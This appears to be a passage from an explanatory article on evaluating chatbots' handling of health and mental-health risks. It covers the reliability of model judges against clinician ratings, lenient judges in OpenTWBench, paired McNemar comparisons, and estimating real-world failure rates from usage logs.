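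Bentley and colleagues recommend against having a model grade itself and suggest combining judges from several companies. They tested four judges, and all agreed well with clinicians. GPT-4o agreed best with clinicians when grading conversations in which it was the chatbot. The other judges showed a similar pattern, so this was probably because those conversations were easier to grade, rather than because of favouritism. The judges still missed some serious failures. They matched 77% to 85% of the ratings that clinicians had put in the most harmful category.

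Adding more judges doesn't help if some of them approve almost everything. OpenTWBench once required three judges to agree on each question, but two of them approved 99% and 92% of the questions. The third approved 36%, so it made nearly all the decisions. OpenTWBench then tested ten candidate judges on questions with deliberate errors, and every competent one found them all. An evaluator could test a safety judge the same way, by inserting clearly dangerous advice into good answers and counting how often the judge flags it.

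Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's prompts and transcripts private so that companies can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the cases are realistic.

### Which claims these tests can support

Selected and synthetic cases work well for comparing models on specific situations, because every model answers the same cases. Suppose two models answer 200 questions about accidental double doses. The old model alone fails on 18, the new model alone fails on 6, and they get the same result on the rest. If the models were equally good, each of the 24 differences would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would then be about 2%, so the new model is probably better on cases like these. OpenAI uses this method, the exact McNemar test, to compare models on its selected cases. A significant result applies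 to real double-dose questions only if the evaluator hasn't chosen cases that favour one of the models.

These tests can also find failures, and one confirmed failure proves that a model can make that mistake. K-Bench, for instance, shows a consistent weakness across 125 combinations of models and settings. They averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but only 79.9 for exploring risk, which includes asking questions to find out how much danger someone is in. A developer can work on that weakness without knowing how many users it affects.

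Claims about frequency require data from real use. *AI Psychosis* (2026) simulated users from old Reddit posts and describes the resulting conversations as controlled stress tests that don't faithfully reproduce real users. To estimate how often a model fails in deployment, an evaluator has to multiply the failure rate in each situation by how often that situation occurs in a usage log, then add the results.

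Suppose accidental double doses occur in 8 of every 100,000 conversations and indirect hints of suicide in 2, and a model fails on 10% of the double-dose test cases and 40% of the suicide test cases. If it failed at the same rates in real use, each situation would contribute 0.8 failures per 100,000 conversations, for a total of 1.6. If real double-dose questions are easier than the test cases and the model fails on only 2% of them, the total is 0.96. The total could also be higher than 1.6 if real users leave out details that the test cases include.

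The evaluator can check by having the model answer real double-dose questions and grading the replies with the same judge. In 100 replies, a 10% failure rate would produce about ten failures and a 2% rate about two. At a rate of 8 per 100,000 conversations, finding 100 such questions would require searching about 1.25 million conversations, so the evaluator would need a screener.
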